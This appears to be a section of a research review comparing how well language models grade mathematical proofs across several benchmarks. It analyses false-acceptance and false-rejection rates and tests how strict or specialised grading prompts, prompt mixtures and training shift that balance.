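The true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed proofs that graders rejected, fell by 12.3 points on average when a rejection counted only if the grader gave the right reasons. gpt-oss-120b judged those reasons by comparing each grader's objections with the experts' notes, and its judgments agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct proofs that graders accepted, hardly changed, because a grader that accepts a correct proof has no error to explain.

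The drop would be larger if rejections for the wrong reason received no credit. A rejection gets full credit if it identifies every relevant error without adding a significant false objection. It gets three quarters if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false objections. It still gets half if it misses the fatal error. A grader that rejected every flawed proof for false reasons would therefore have a TNR of 50%.

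GPT-5.5-xhigh averaged about 0.75 per correct rejection. It would get that average if it always found the fatal error but left something out, or if half of its rejections were entirely right and the other half missed the real problem. The published averages can't distinguish these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 0.92, so it can have missed the real problem in at most about 15% of its correct rejections. It caught the fewest flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them matched the experts' reasons most closely.

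### Error rates on other collections

Graders look much better in the Open Proof Corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues asked each grader for a yes-or-no verdict on 292 held-out proofs, mostly of high-school competition problems, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of them. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of double-graded proofs, but those proofs came from the whole corpus, not just the held-out set. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that language models judge proofs at a human level.

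The comparison supports this for the best models on competition problems, with some reservations. Two judges who each make independent mistakes on 5% of proofs will agree about 90% of the time. If GPT-5's mistakes were also independent of the judges', its 89.3% agreement would mean it was right about 94% of the time, nearly as often as a judge. However, most disagreements between judges arose because one had overlooked an error. GPT-5 and a judge may both miss the same subtle error, and the test would then count their shared mistake as agreement.

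The paper reports overall accuracy, but not how often graders accept correct proofs or reject flawed ones. A grader that rejected all 292 proofs would be right 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 (61.4%). GPT-5 made about 31 mistakes, so it accepted at most 17% of the flawed proofs and rejected at most 30% of the correct ones. It would reach either limit only if all its mistakes were of that kind.

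Dekoninck and colleagues also tested graders on 560 solutions to Putnam problems.

| Grader | Accuracy, mostly high-school problems | Accuracy, Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 72.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than o4-mini on the first set and much less accurate on the second. OPC-R1-8B is a version of R1-Qwen3-8B trained on the corpus's human labels. Its advantage over the original model shrank from 13 points to 3 on the Putnam problems, almost none of which were in its training data. Good results on one kind of proof may therefore not carry over to another.

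Ma and colleagues instead measured how far a grader's scores were from experts' scores on the 0–7 scale. Their best system, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median score. On 435 competition solutions, its average error was 0.93 points. It scored 10.8% of the solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These percentages aren't false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, because a proof that gets 3 points instead of 1 has been graded too generously but still fails.

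ProofGrader's errors were almost balanced, unlike those of most graders on VerifierBench, but it had the advantage of using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave newly generated schemes to a single run of o3, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. ProofGrader's average error was lower, at 0.43 points, on solutions by two much weaker models, largely because about 70% of those solutions deserved zero and were easy to recognize as failures.

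#### Two tests of GPT-5.2

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders on university-level proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring them from 0 to 1. Two experts scored each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allows one small oversight, such as an omitted minor case.

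The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the graders. The approximate figures follow from the published pass rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but mainly because the flawed proofs it accepted partly offset the correct ones it rejected. It accepted two fifths of the flawed proofs and rejected an eighth of the correct ones.

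The 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick may overstate its leniency. Gonzalez and colleagues asked each grader for a score before an explanation. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't reason at length before it answers, so it had to score each proof without first working through it.

GPT-5.2 also graded proofs on VerifierBench, though QEDBench used the more powerful Pro version. The false-acceptance rate was 35% on VerifierBench and 38% on QEDBench, but the false-rejection rate was 33% on VerifierBench and only about 9% on QEDBench. The scoring rules probably explain much of that difference. On QEDBench, a grader can point out a small oversight, award 0.9 and still pass the proof. On VerifierBench, a grader that lists even one substantive error is counted as rejecting the proof. The difficulty filter may also have contributed, as may the rubric QEDBench gave its graders for each problem.

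### Why flawed proofs get through

Kong and colleagues classified the mistakes of two graders. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 correct ones, while Intern-S2 accepted 251 flawed proofs but rejected only 17 correct ones. The table sorts the false acceptances by the kind of error the grader missed. The examples illustrate each kind of error and don't necessarily come from proofs these two graders accepted.

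| Missed error | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 | Splits a vector space into smaller pieces without showing that the split is possible |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 | Uses the wrong row when calculating a probability |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 | Takes limits at two points without ensuring that the function is continuous there |
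| Misread problem | 11 | 33 | Replaces \|x\| > M with x > M, which leaves out large negative values |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 | Credits step 4 with a result from steps 2 and 3 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 | Says that a number isn't the root of any polynomial of a certain kind when it is |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 | Proves a property by assuming an equivalent one |
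| Other | 2 | 7 | Assumes that a space has finitely many dimensions |

Logical leaps account for almost half of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances, but they may be the most common errors in the collection rather than the hardest to detect. A comparison with Intern-S2, which read the same proofs, is more informative. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed about half as many leaps as Intern-S2, and about a third as many incomplete arguments and misread problems. It was only slightly better at catching wrong references to earlier steps, where the mathematics is otherwise correct. A user who only wants to know whether the theorem has been proved may not mind those 11 false acceptances.

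#### Fatal gaps that look like omissions

An unproved claim in a proof may be a routine step the author left out, a true statement that is hard to prove, or a false statement that could invalidate the argument. A routine omission and a false statement can look the same on the page, so the grader has to try to prove the claim or look for a counterexample.

Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader often treated false claims as true ones that lacked justification, and gave partial credit. They read 50 solutions on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs had missed the expert score by two points or more. In a solution to a 2024 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that a certain function was never negative. The function does take negative values, which invalidates the whole argument.

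A marking scheme may make this mistake easier, because a solution can go through the expected stages with a false claim in one of them. In another overrated solution, o3 followed the expected structure but rewrote a key condition incorrectly, then wrongly claimed that a whole range of number pairs satisfied the condition.

ProofGrader also gave too much credit for impressive methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one APMO problem with an elaborate argument about heights and paths that required the paths not to cross, but it never checked that they didn't. ProofGrader rewarded the overall plan and the technical vocabulary without checking this either.

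On QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick were somewhat more generous to proofs with dense mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro was not. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so formatting explains very little of the variation. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that, in the written comments, experts penalized missing assumptions and broken chains of reasoning, while the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure.

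#### Grading without a marking scheme

Graders were too generous when they had to judge a solution's progress without help. Ma and colleagues gave each model a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the grader's score minus the experts' score, averaged and in points out of 7, so a positive number means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
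|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. Without either document, o3 scored bad proofs too high and good ones too low. It overrated solutions worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, and its scores for solutions worth 5 to 7 points were 0.8 points lower than when it had both documents.

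The documents could also help the grader find a fatal error. Without them, o3 called a proof for one Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues found that 80% of the 20 solutions on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most were polished but had a fundamental logical error.

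Dekoninck and colleagues found much less benefit from reference solutions. Adding a reference solution raised o3's accuracy from 83.1% to 85.9%, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%, and barely changed GPT-5's, all within the margin of error. This is compatible with the larger benefit found elsewhere, because grading on the 0–7 scale requires deciding how many points partial progress earns, while yes-or-no grading does not. In Ma and colleagues' results, too, the reference solution helped less than the marking scheme.

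Graders can be lenient even with a detailed rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro had an expert-revised rubric for every QEDBench problem and still accepted 38% of the flawed proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave it a rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without proof. Its correlation with the experts' scores moved only from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error from 0.13 to 0.14. They conclude that the model largely ignored the added rules. But the experts had scored by the original rubric, so this comparison doesn't directly test how well the model followed the new rules.

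### Why correct proofs fail

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because of what Kong and colleagues call over-strict penalization. It treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. In their example, the grader rejects a valid proof about the stability of a system because the proof uses a standard linear approximation without rederiving it.

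Intern-S2 made 12 of its 17 false rejections for the same reason. Another five came from an interpretation mismatch, in which the grader accepts one convention but rejects an equivalent one. Kong and colleagues give an example from probability theory involving the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers that can be built from either open or closed intervals. The grader rejects a valid proof because it uses closed intervals instead of open ones.

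The experts labeled a proof as flawed if it omitted even a small justification, unless the omission was conventional. GPT-5.5-xhigh therefore had to report some omissions and ignore others, although specialists might disagree about which ones are conventional. Some of its 94 mistakes probably reflect a different standard of rigor more than a failure to follow the mathematics.

Ma and colleagues found three reasons why ProofGrader gave too little credit:

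- It penalized abandoned attempts. DeepSeek-R1 began one APMO solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. Human graders judged the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors heavily.
- It counted one flaw twice. A single error could cost a solution several stages of the marking scheme and also trigger a separate deduction for a major error, which could reduce substantial progress to zero.
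- It demanded too much detail. In a solution to a 2023 USAMO problem, o3 used a valid method but mislabeled a point. ProofGrader then treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproved.

Geometry proofs are especially vulnerable to an objection that spreads from one step to later ones, because a statement about one angle may support a chain of later statements. ProofGrader's scores on these proofs were unstable. It sometimes ignored a broken step and sometimes rejected a long chain of reasoning because of a routine step.

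Conventions also differ between branches of mathematics. On QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis 0.14 and 0.15 points lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the graders penalized proofs for omitting routine steps, which specialists in that field often leave out when they calculate integrals along curves. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 points too high.

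The quality of the proofs may explain some of this contrast. The models that wrote them did very well in complex analysis and often badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9%. A grader can hardly score proofs too high on average when most deserve full marks, but it has more room to score too high than too low when most deserve low marks. Calculating TPR and TNR separately for each field would show how much of the difference comes from the graders.

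### Do better proof writers make better graders?

To compare writing with grading, Kong and colleagues had each model write a proof for each of 31 doctoral-level problems and grade 91 existing proofs for the same problems. A grader the team had trained scored the new proofs. The table shows seven of the eleven entries, in order of writing score. The grading scores take reasons into account.

| Model | Writing score | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
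|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 21.8 | 96.1 | 33.7 | 49.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

Better writers were generally better at rejecting flawed proofs. Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for reverse order to 1 for the same order, was 0.784 between writing score and TNR but only 0.214 between writing score and Balanced F1. The best writer, GPT-5.5-xhigh, rejected almost half of the correct proofs, while GLM-5.2 had the highest Balanced F1 with a much lower writing score.

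Kong and colleagues infer that finding serious errors and writing rigorous proofs draw on related abilities. Differences in strictness could explain part of the result, because models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more correct ones (a correlation of −0.492 with the TPR). With only eleven entries, though, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance, whereas one of 0.784 rarely would. The entries aren't fully independent either, since two are the same model on different reasoning settings.

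Moving GPT-5.5 from its high to its extra-high setting raised its proof-writing score on 200 undergraduate problems from 53.3 to 64.5, but its Balanced F1 for verdicts on VerifierBench stayed at 76.0. This suggests that what improves writing doesn't necessarily improve grading. GPT-5.5-xhigh also overlooked kinds of error that it seldom made itself. Reasoning errors and structural errors, such as a missing case, were the main fault in only 28 of its 94 failed proofs, but as a grader it missed 99 such errors in other models' proofs.

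A model may also grade poorly on problems it can't solve. When Ma and colleagues withheld the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 overrated solutions by 1.4 points on problems where its own proofs had earned at most 2 points. But other models' solutions to these hard problems also tend to be poor, and o3 overrated poor solutions in general, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the problem's difficulty from that of the solution's quality.

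Models also have trouble judging their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and more than 79% of the proofs from every other model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own work, though the differences were small and Qwen3-235B was an exception. A grader can misjudge its own proofs without favoring them, so these results are compatible with Gonzalez and colleagues' finding that graders had almost no tendency to give higher scores to models from the same family. In Ma and colleagues' tests, single runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own solutions 1.42 points too high on average, while o3 scored its own 0.37 points too low.

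## Does a stricter grading instruction change the balance?

A stricter instruction usually makes a grader reject more proofs, both flawed and correct. Where researchers have published enough to calculate both error rates, most of the change seems to be a trade, with fewer flawed proofs accepted but more correct ones rejected. This can help a lenient grader, but it hurts one that was already strict. Some prompts reduce both kinds of error, and these state which flaws matter or give the grader a particular way to search for them. There is little evidence that a more suspicious tone adds anything.

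### Moving the cutoff or telling proofs apart

Suppose a grader assigns each proof a level of suspicion and rejects those above a cutoff. Flawed proofs get higher levels on average, but some correct proofs look more suspicious than some flawed ones, so any cutoff produces some mistakes. A stricter instruction might only lower the cutoff. The grader would then accept fewer flawed proofs but reject more correct ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Alternatively, the instruction might make the grader check something it would have skipped. That separates flawed proofs from correct ones more clearly, so both error rates can fall.

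A standard statistical model puts a number on the separation. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. The table shows one hypothetical grader at three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
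|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2 |
| Middle | 84% | 84% | 84% | 2 |
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 74% | 2 |

Balanced accuracy changes by ten points across the three rows, although the grader is equally good at telling flawed proofs from correct ones in all of them. A change in balanced accuracy therefore can't show whether a prompt affected the grader's ability to tell proofs apart or only its strictness. The separate rates for catching flawed proofs and accepting correct ones can, if they come from the same model and the same proofs. If one prompt beats another on both rates, the grader has improved by the test's standard, whatever the shape of the curves. When one rate rises and the other falls, d′ gives a rough answer that assumes the curves are bell-shaped.

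Even an improvement in both rates doesn't necessarily mean that the grader has become better at mathematics. If the experts failed every proof with a missing case and the grader had been passing such proofs, an instruction to count missing cases as errors would bring its verdicts closer to the experts' labels, though it may already have been detecting the gaps.

### What the strict GIMO prompt did

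Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on low and high reasoning settings, and four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models judged human-graded, Olympiad-level proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. ProofArena contains solutions to problems from three 2025 competitions.

Each model graded with three prompts. IMOBench is the standard prompt and gives little guidance on how to grade. ProofBench7pt describes what each level of the 0–7 scale means. GIMO, the strictest, comes from a Gemini-based system for solving IMO problems. This prompt requires the grader to check every step in order, report every issue, and not fix errors or fill gaps.

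GIMO sorts issues into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the support is incomplete. After a gap, the grader must assume that the conclusion holds and keep reading. This resembles the distinction between fatal and repairable errors, but the final verdict doesn't record it. The grader may answer only yes or no, and the prompt allows "yes" only if every step is rigorously justified. One small gap can therefore lead to the same verdict as a false central claim.

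With the GIMO prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected many correct ones. Balanced accuracy fell most for GPT-5.2 on its high setting, by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and TNR, so their sum fell by 54.6 points. Unless GPT-5.2 became worse at rejecting flawed proofs, which would be surprising under this prompt, its acceptance rate on correct proofs fell by at least that much, so it must have rejected more than half of them.

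Naik and colleagues suggest that checking step by step may make a grader miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. They didn't test this explanation, and the yes-or-no rule could also be responsible. The size of the drop doesn't show that GPT-5.2 became worse at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. A grader with a d′ of 3 can accept 93% of correct proofs and reject 93% of flawed ones. If it became strict enough to accept only 32% of correct proofs, with the same d′, it would lose the same 27 points.

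### Both error rates under three prompts

Mahdavi and colleagues compared GIMO with two milder prompts on three open models and published enough figures to calculate both rates. The first milder prompt, General Summary, comes from ProcessBench and instructs the grader to analyze each step and stop at the first error, but sets no standard of rigor. The second, OPC, contains nearly the same rules that Dekoninck and colleagues gave their human judges for the Open Proof Corpus, including the list of defects that lower the score by only a point.

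Mahdavi and colleagues' accuracy figures for gpt-oss-120b imply that about 22% of the ProofBench proofs were correct under their six-point rule. We can use that share to calculate the TNR from precision and recall. The table shows the resulting rates, with each verdict decided by a majority of five runs.

| Grader | Prompt | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | General Summary | 67.1% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 1.8 |
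| | OPC | 78.5% | 92.1% | 85.3% | 2.2 |
| | GIMO | 26.2% | 99.6% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 86.6% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 1.1 |
| | OPC | 91.1% | 60.2% | 75.7% | 1.6 |
| | GIMO | 55.8% | 95.0% | 75.4% | 1.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General Summary | 82.0% | 62.2% | 72.1% | 1.2 |
| | OPC | 88.9% | 66.2% | 77.5% | 1.6 |
| | GIMO | 60.9% | 93.6% | 77.2% | 1.8 |

Replacing General Summary with OPC improved both rates for all three models. OPC specifies which omissions to allow and which to penalize, so the grader no longer has to infer the standard. This may account for the whole improvement.

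Replacing OPC with GIMO, by contrast, lowered the share of correct proofs accepted by between 28 and 52 percentage points, while d′ fell slightly for one model and rose slightly for the other two. This is close to what a change of cutoff alone would produce. The d′ for gpt-oss-120b with GIMO is especially uncertain because that grader accepted only about one flawed proof in the collection.

The effect of switching from the OPC prompt to GIMO depended on how many flawed proofs a model already rejected. With the OPC prompt, Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5-Air accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs, and GIMO left their balanced accuracy almost unchanged. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b already rejected 92% of the flawed proofs with the OPC prompt, so it had little room to improve, and its balanced accuracy fell by 22 points with GIMO.

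A user may still prefer the strict prompt when correct proofs are rare. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, at most one in six of the ProofArena proofs was correct. With the OPC prompt, only 23% of those that Qwen3-30B accepted were correct. The stricter GIMO prompt raised that share to 58%, and Qwen3-30B still accepted 87% of the correct proofs. For gpt-oss-120b, the stricter prompt raised the share from 46% to 94% but lowered the acceptance rate on correct proofs from 99% to 45%.

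Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 candidate proofs for two hard USAMO problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a reference solution didn't fix this, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgments.

#### A test with known final answers

ProofBench can't show whether GIMO's extra rejections were mathematically justified or only matched the experts' preference for detail. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore also used 19 difficult problems with integer answers. For each, they collected equal numbers of worked solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a grader that accepted solutions at random would be right about the final answer half the time.

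With the OPC prompt, Qwen3-30B accepted 67% of the solutions with a right answer, and 60% of all the solutions it accepted had a right answer. With the stricter GIMO prompt, it accepted only 16% of the solutions with a right answer, and the share of accepted solutions with a right answer rose only to 65%. The stricter prompt made it reject most of the good solutions without making it much better at distinguishing them from bad ones. With GIMO, gpt-oss-120b accepted only 2% of the solutions with a right answer.

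Some of those rejections were probably justified, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But a solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, so a grader that had become much better at finding errors should have separated solutions with right and wrong answers more clearly.

#### Training in place of strict wording

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B on human labels from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. After training, the choice of prompt mattered much less. The grader's precision on ProofArena went from 23% to 54% with the OPC prompt and from 58% to 50% with the GIMO prompt. Training made the grader more lenient with the GIMO prompt, and it now accepted about 95% of the correct proofs with either prompt.

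The trained grader scored well on proofs, but its results on the final-answer test barely differed from those of the untrained grader with GIMO. With the OPC prompt, it accepted 17% of the solutions with a right answer, and 63% of the solutions it accepted had a right answer. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly calibrated the grader and did little for its mathematical reasoning. On ProofBench, d′ with the OPC prompt rose from 1.6 to 1.9, so training may also have modestly improved its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Training on labels can evidently set a grader's cutoff, which makes strict wording less necessary.

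### Prompts written against particular mistakes

Naik and colleagues wanted to know why the smaller models did worse than the frontier ones. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average, but the two groups' false-rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers read the false acceptances and found two recurring failures.

A grader can repeat a proof's flawed reasoning and approve it. With the standard prompt, gpt-oss-120b accepted a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without investigating it. The same model caught the error with a prompt called Logic Chain Verifier, which asks the grader to identify each claim and its premises and then check whether the claim follows.

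In the second failure, the grader silently repairs the proof. When one proof left its case analysis incomplete, gpt-oss-120b invented the missing justification and accepted the proof. A model that can solve the problem may be especially prone to this, because it can supply what the author left out. Another prompt, Proof Repair, uses this tendency by telling the grader to look for changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any.

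These two prompts came from an automated search. Naik and colleagues took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 flawed and 60 correct. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof using the reference solution and marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then rewrote a set of prompts until at least one of them led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in almost every flawed proof. A second run of gpt-oss-120b checked whether the objection raised in the first run matched the description, so a prompt could not succeed by rejecting everything.

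The final set of 12 prompts found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs. (The paper's introduction gives the number of missed errors as five, not three.) Naik and colleagues infer that even small models have the mathematical ability to verify these proofs and only need the right prompts to use it. The result is weaker than it sounds because the grader gets 12 chances per proof and succeeds if any one of them works. The prompts were also tested on the same proofs used to write them.

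Claude Code was supposed to keep the prompts general, but some contain suspiciously specific advice. One warns about lemmas that remove an edge to divide a tree (a kind of network without loops) and includes the counterexample. The prompts also worked less well with a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, which found errors in only 90 of the 140 proofs. About 85% of those errors matched the descriptions.

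#### Two kinds of skepticism

Extreme Skeptic, the harshest of the 12 prompts, instructs the grader to presume that the proof is incorrect. Even with this prompt, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs.

Naik and colleagues also ran each prompt on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Extreme Skeptic accepted few flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. False Lemma Verifier, which looks for counterexamples to the lemmas a proof states, rejected very few correct proofs but missed many errors. The standard prompt accepted more flawed proofs than any other prompt. The highest false-rejection rate among the 12 prompts was 37.3%, and Naik and colleagues consider the set too strict for general use. Rejecting a proof if any one of the prompts rejects it would give a false-rejection rate of at least 37.3%.

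Skeptical Grading, a prompt from a later set, also describes the grader as extremely skeptical, but it allows rejection only for a specific, unfixable flaw. This standard is more lenient than the main experiment's labels, which require all 7 points.

A proof that lost a point for a repairable slip should pass under Skeptical Grading, and the test would count that pass as a false acceptance. Naik and colleagues don't report how the prompt performs by itself, so their results don't show that its wording explains the success of the group it belongs to.

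### Why a mixture of prompts did better

That group came from a second search, in which Claude Code tried to maximize balanced accuracy instead of error detection. After 30 rounds it had several promising combinations, and Naik and colleagues chose among them by testing on 400 more proofs. The chosen combination runs the grader 12 times, five times with the same general grading prompt and seven times with specialized ones. Besides Skeptical Grading, the specialized prompts include one that compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asks and one that checks the conditions of every theorem the proof uses.

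A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 runs accept it. A proof that all five general runs reject can't pass, because only seven votes remain, and one that all five accept still needs three votes from the specialized prompts. One severe prompt therefore can't reject a proof that most of the others accept.

On IMO-GradingBench, the mixture reduced both false acceptances and false rejections for Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120b, which changing the cutoff alone can't do. For gpt-oss-120b, both error rates were about 14%. GPT-5.2 on its high setting had a false-acceptance rate of 5%, so gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly three times as many flawed proofs, although the paper's appendix describes its rate as well below GPT-5.2's.

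IMO-GradingBench includes the proofs used to design the mixture, so the results on the other two collections are better evidence. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2% with the mixture, a gain of 9.7 points, although the abstract gives 9.1 as the maximum. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The same 12 calls helped all four open models, even though the search had used only gpt-oss-120b.

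Naik and colleagues also checked whether the extra runs alone explained the gain. They ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favorable voting threshold after seeing the results. The mixture still did better on both balanced accuracy and self-consistency. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt and running it once did no better than an ordinary prompt.

Repeated grading helps little when the grader's verdicts on a proof are split. Suppose the grader accepts a proof two thirds of the time, and a proof needs eight acceptances out of 12 to pass. The vote will then pass that proof about 63% of the time. Three single readings would all agree in 33% of cases, and three 12-run votes would all agree in 30%, so the vote is no more stable than a single reading. A different prompt may lead the grader to catch an error that it would otherwise miss every time, and may also shift split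 verdicts clearly to one side.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of strictness. The mixture's strict and lenient prompts also direct the grader to look for different things, and Naik and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with 12 prompts that differed only in strictness.

### Strict adherence to a marking scheme

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed a grader to train a small proof-writing model. They compared five grading prompts using a measure that ignores constant differences in severity. For each problem, they subtracted the model's average score from its score for each solution, did the same with the human scores, and measured how far apart the results were. If human graders give three solutions 7, 3 and 2 points and a model gives them 5, 1 and 0, the model's error is zero because it is two points harsher on every solution.

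The test used gpt-oss-20b and 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems. All five prompts included a marking scheme.

| Prompt | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| ProofBench Strict | 1.21 |
| GIMO | 1.36 |
| ProofBench | 1.43 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| OPC | 1.57 |

Making a grader uniformly harsher would not improve its result on this measure, so the strict ProofBench prompt must have changed the scores in some other way. The comparison is nearly controlled because the strict and ordinary prompts share most of their text. Under the ordinary prompt, the marking scheme is advisory and the grader should not require its particular steps, while under the strict prompt the grader must follow the scheme when awarding points.

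"Strict" has a narrower meaning here than in Extreme Skeptic. It means following the marking scheme closely, without presuming that the proof contains errors. The human graders on these competitions also used marking schemes, so a model that followed one closely would agree with them more often. The same instruction could be harmful if a proof used a valid method that the scheme didn't cover.

The adapted OPC prompt in this comparison includes a warning that language models often bluff and hide their mistakes, and an instruction to be very careful and strict. Its error was the largest of the five, though almost the same as that of a simple prompt with no such warning. The prompts differ in too many other ways to attribute the error to the warning, but the warning clearly didn't guarantee a good result. Qu and colleagues give no margins of error and tested the five prompts on only one model.

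### Tone, rules and procedure

The same difficulty affects nearly every comparison of strict and lenient prompts. GIMO differs from OPC in its tone, its standard for a correct proof and its checking procedure. Procedure alone can have a large effect. When Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b divide each ProofBench proof into steps and judge the steps separately, the TPR fell from 78.5% to 36.4%, while the TNR rose to about 99%. This result was similar to GIMO's, even without a harsher tone.

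The experiment that comes closest to testing tone alone involves computer code instead of proofs. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two human graders had already marked every submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average.

The strict prompt began by describing the model as a harsh teaching assistant. It then instructed the model to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work and no partial credit for any task that didn't run correctly. With this opening, 14 of 17 open models missed the human average by at least 8 points. Three gave nearly every student zero.

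Habibullah and colleagues then kept the second and third sentences and changed only the adjective in the first, using "strict", "rigorous" or "fair". Across five models, this moved the average error by between 0.94 and 2.15 points, in no consistent direction. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, still gave zeros when the adjective was "fair". In another test on three models, the harsh first sentence without the other two changed the error by less than 2 points. Adding both rules raised the error to between 20 and 26 points.

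For these models, the rules about withholding credit caused most of the added error, and the tone caused little. Extreme Skeptic and Skeptical Grading also share a tone and differ in their rules, so the rules may matter more than the tone there too. But grading exam code with partial credit is a different task from judging a proof, and stronger models were less sensitive to the rules. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, without the collapse seen in smaller models.

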